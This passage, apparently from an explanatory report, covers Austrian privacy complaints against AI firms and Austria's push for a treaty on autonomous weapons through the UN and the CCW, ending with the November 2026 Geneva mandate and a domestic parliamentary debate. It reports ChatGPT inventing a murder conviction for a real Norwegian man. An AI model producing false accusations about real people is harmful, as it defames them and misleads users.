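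A second complaint concerns a much more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025). None of this had happened, but the answer named his real home town, which made the story more believable (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority that OpenAI had breached the duty of accuracy (noyb, 2025). It wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model.

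ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by the time of the complaint. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web, so the improvement came from a product change, not a regulator. The Irish commission has taken over this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

### Meta and the users' posts

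In spring 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. Instead of asking for consent, it relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without permission if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Users who do not want their data used this way have to object.

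noyb filed complaints in eleven countries in June 2024, including Austria, and demanded that Meta ask users to opt in. It pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising a year earlier, and argued that an open-ended plan to develop AI deserved no better treatment. The difficulty of correcting a model strengthens the case for asking first, since an objection can keep posts out of future training but does little about what a model has already learned. Meta argued that its AI needed European data to understand European languages and culture, and that few people would go to the trouble of opting in.

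Meta paused the plan within days, at the request of the Irish commission. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities jointly concluded that legitimate interest can justify AI training in some cases, depending on the safeguards. Meta then announced that it would start on 27 May 2025, with a simpler objection form and more notice. noyb threatened to seek an injunction and raised the possibility of a class action.

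A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, went to court first. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI. The judges found in summary proceedings that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private. Meta began training four days later. The ruling does not bind Austrian courts, and a full trial could still end differently, but it made an early victory for noyb much less likely.

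The law may also change in Meta's favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that would expressly state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. The Datenschutzbehörde outlined the proposed changes in its newsletter that December. They are separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

Pressure on X, formerly Twitter, had a more lasting result. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission took the company to court for training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, and noyb filed complaints in nine countries. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August.

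Enforcement has been harder against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photos on the internet. In 2023, acting on a complaint from noyb, the DSB found that the company had broken the law and ordered it to delete the complainant's data, but did not fine it. Authorities in other EU countries did fine Clearview, which largely ignored the fines. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping that prosecutors could pursue the company's managers personally if they travel to Europe.

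## How is Austria pursuing a ban on autonomous weapons?

Austria is working for a treaty against autonomous weapons in both New York and Geneva. Its resolutions in the UN General Assembly have passed by large majorities since 2023. In Geneva, where decisions need consensus, the parties to the CCW agreed on 21 November 2026 to draft an instrument within two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

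### The two-tier approach

Austria proposes to ban autonomous weapons that lack human control and to regulate all others. Most supporters of a treaty want something similar, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and many would also ban every autonomous weapon that targets people.

The ban would cover a drone that circles over a city for hours and attacks anyone its software takes for an enemy fighter, because whoever launched it could not know whom it would kill, or where. The Phalanx gun, which many navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, also finds its targets and fires by itself, since a crew has only seconds to react. It would probably stay legal but regulated, because it fires only at fast objects approaching the ship and the crew decides when to switch it on and off. Rules for such weapons could limit the kinds of target, the area and the length of operation.

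Many cases are harder to judge. Some drones in Ukraine lock on to a vehicle that the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone if jamming cuts the radio link. If the same drone searches an area for vehicles by itself, whether a human has enough control depends on how well the operator knows what else is there. The two-tier approach alone does not define how much control is enough, so a treaty would have to.

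Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, was one of the architects of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) gives the reasons for Austria's position that he presented to Asian and Pacific governments in April. The legal reason is that humanitarian law was written for humans. An attacker must tell civilians from fighters and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. These judgements depend on the situation, and a court needs a person to hold responsible for them. Kmentt therefore wants the law to tie the effects of force to a human decision.

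The ethical objection is that a machine should not decide who dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Better technology could resolve much of the legal objection but not the ethical one.

On security, Kmentt fears an arms race, accidental escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Autonomous weapons will be fairly cheap and easy to sell, unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare material and large factories. Kmentt also expects states to use them outside war, where human rights law applies. The expert talks in Geneva concentrate on humanitarian law and largely leave that subject out.

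### Why Austria went to the General Assembly

By 2023, CCW states had discussed autonomous weapons for nine years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch reported that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals to negotiate one. The General Assembly needs only a majority and includes all 193 UN members, while the CCW has 128 parties. Kmentt said Austria wanted to "democratize" the discussion because few countries build these weapons but every country will face the consequences.

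Austria started with a joint statement in 2022, which 70 states supported. It then put forward a resolution with a group of other states every year from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the votes for and against each resolution, and the abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 on 1 November | 152–4–11 on 22 December | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia (in the First Committee) |
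| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 on 5 November | 166–3–15 on 2 December | Belarus, North Korea and Russia (in the full Assembly) |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 on 6 November | 164–6–7 on 1 December | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (in the full Assembly) |

The two counts differ partly because some states miss one of the votes. In 2023, for example, 177 states voted in the committee and only 167 in the full Assembly.

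In its 2023 resolution, the General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on autonomous weapons and write a report. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition of more than 250 organisations, welcomed the step but regretted that the text did not call for negotiations. The coalition's *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists the resolution's sponsors, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists its five opponents. Guterres published his report in August 2024, drawing on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups.

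In 2024 the Assembly arranged two days of consultations in New York, open to all states. It again did not open treaty negotiations, mainly because the United States and a few others opposed them. A small number of heavily armed states had forced the sponsors to narrow the text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had sponsored the 2023 draft but did not sponsor the 2024 or 2025 drafts.

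Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025. The meetings let governments discuss subjects that get little time in Geneva, such as ethics and human rights, but could not produce a treaty. That autumn Austria did not ask for another round. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised this because the new text only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges".

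Resolution 80/57 instead called on the CCW states to finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Austria was therefore using the General Assembly in New York to put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva, where a conference in 2026 had to decide what came next. The resolution lost some support among the powers that matter most. The United States and Israel voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), although neither had opposed the previous one. India moved the other way, voting against in 2023 and abstaining in 2024, but it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2025.

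A fourth resolution followed in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* almost certainly refers to the First Committee's vote that autumn, because the number matches none of the six earlier votes and the coalition has published a count under a similar title after each committee vote. The full Assembly usually votes in December.

These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote for a report or more talks without wanting binding rules. But Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states, about two thirds of the UN's members, that have expressed general support for a binding instrument.

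### The Vienna conference of 2024

Between the first and second resolutions, Austria held a conference called "Humanity at the Crossroads" in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. It drew about 1,000 people from more than 140 countries, including diplomats, researchers, military experts and campaigners.

Alexander Schallenberg (ÖVP), then foreign minister, called the situation this generation's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He argued that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that states had to agree on rules while they still could. At the very least, he argued, humans, not machines, should decide who lives and dies.

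The Austrian chair's summary noted broad agreement on the two-tier approach. It warned of an arms race and of weapons reaching armed groups, and committed its supporters to work urgently for a legal instrument. Austria invited other governments to endorse the summary. It has no legal force because Austria wrote it as host and the participants did not negotiate the wording.

Austria had used this method before, at a 2014 conference in Vienna where it issued a pledge to work towards outlawing nuclear weapons. More than 120 states eventually joined the pledge, which helped build the majority that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty in 2017. The 2024 summary has not led to separate treaty talks, and Austria has so far kept trying to get a mandate from the CCW.

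### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A Dutch-led CCW expert group had been working on a text since 2024. Its task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states could work on the content without first deciding whether it would be a treaty. Austria was one of the most active participants. According to a count by Automated Decision Research, only Russia spoke more often in the March 2026 session.

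By early September, 76 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 parties had agreed on a version of it. But according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

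The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting (*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

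Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some of the formal meetings. Reuters reported that delegates argued over a handful of words through the last night and finished after four in the morning. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so states have a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. They must do so by consensus, and the result may be a political declaration.

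The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the mandate a significant achievement. He told AFP that the talks should determine which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). This division is close to Austria's two tiers. The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed the result in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

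Austrian Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger (NEOS), however, called the outcome disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem. She said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating mandate and would continue its efforts, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026).

The mandate goes slightly further than the previous one because states are now supposed to write the instrument itself, not only its elements. However, it does not settle the main dispute, and any party can still block the final text in 2028. The CCW's last weapon ban, on blinding lasers, dates from 1995. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, according to Reuters.

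### The case against a treaty

Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the states blocking binding rules before the conference. Their arguments overlap, although they are rivals in other respects.

The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, so a commander who releases a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks it. Many states also check that new weapons are legal before using them. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it prefers to a treaty. Kmentt replies that the old principles need translating for machines, and that the Geneva text does this while keeping humans accountable. Existing law does cover these weapons, but its general rules do not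 specify how much human control a weapon needs. States also mostly keep their weapons reviews secret, so outsiders cannot check how strictly they apply the law.

India has called a binding treaty premature because states do not share a definition of the weapons. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a careless definition could ban missile defences that navies have used for decades. Russia argued in 2017 that the main problem in the debate was the lack of working examples, but drone development in Ukraine has since weakened that argument. Austria answers the objection about definitions by pointing to the expert group's text as a basis for negotiation. The agreement of all 128 parties in September strengthens this answer, although governments accept wording more easily when it does not yet bind them.

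The military argument against a ban is harder to answer. A remote-controlled drone is little use once the enemy jams its signal, and human operators are too slow against a swarm or a missile. The United States has also argued since 2018 that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. States near Russia have reason to take the military argument seriously. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on Austria's 2024 resolution, though of these only Poland abstained again in 2025.

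Austria replies that its proposal would regulate most autonomous weapons rather than ban them, so an army could keep its missile defences. Kmentt also warns of a "race to the bottom" in which each side drops its safeguards because it expects the other to. That risk is a good reason for common rules, but such rules do not help a country whose enemy ignores them.

The remaining objection is that a treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind states that were not going to build the weapons anyway. Kmentt answers that the weapons will spread far beyond the countries developing them. A treaty could still restrict purchases, exports and use by its members, and it might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere.

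The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which Austria helped to draft, is evidence for both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet most producers stopped making the mines and the legal trade nearly disappeared. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Austria seems to accept part of the objection. Kmentt said in April that states must address the concerns of the few hesitant ones, and he hoped to negotiate from the CCW text in a forum where the main powers are present.

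### Should Austria ban the weapons at home?

On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference, the foreign affairs committee of the National Council unanimously backed the campaign in a resolution proposed by the three governing parties. The committee asked Meinl-Reisinger to keep working for a binding ban on autonomous weapons without human control over "critical functions", above all the choice of targets and the use of force. It also asked her to seek international rules for all other autonomous weapons and a common EU position, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). Such a resolution expresses a political wish and does not change the law.

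The Greens also filed a motion calling for an Austrian law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and that select and attack human targets by themselves. David Stögmüller of the Greens said Austria needed such a law to argue its case credibly abroad. He believed the resistance came from a single department of the defence ministry.

Gudrun Kugler (ÖVP) replied that the coalition agreed with the Greens on practically all the core demands but had reservations about Austria acting alone. The FPÖ said it could vote for both motions. Its deputy Reifberger considered AI in warfare highly questionable, partly because the technology makes mistakes. He wanted the ban to be one of a few core issues for Austria in the UN Security Council.

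Kugler's objection is weaker than it sounds, because Austria has acted alone before. Its national ban on anti-personnel mines took effect in January 1997, eleven months before states signed the international treaty. The Greens' proposal is also fairly narrow. It covers weapons that attack people unpredictably, so it would not affect air defence systems. The better argument for waiting is that an Austrian definition might later differ from the international one and complicate joint arms purchases with other European states. A national ban would also do little to restrain the countries that are developing the weapons. Even with the FPÖ's support, the Greens would need votes from the coalition to pass it.
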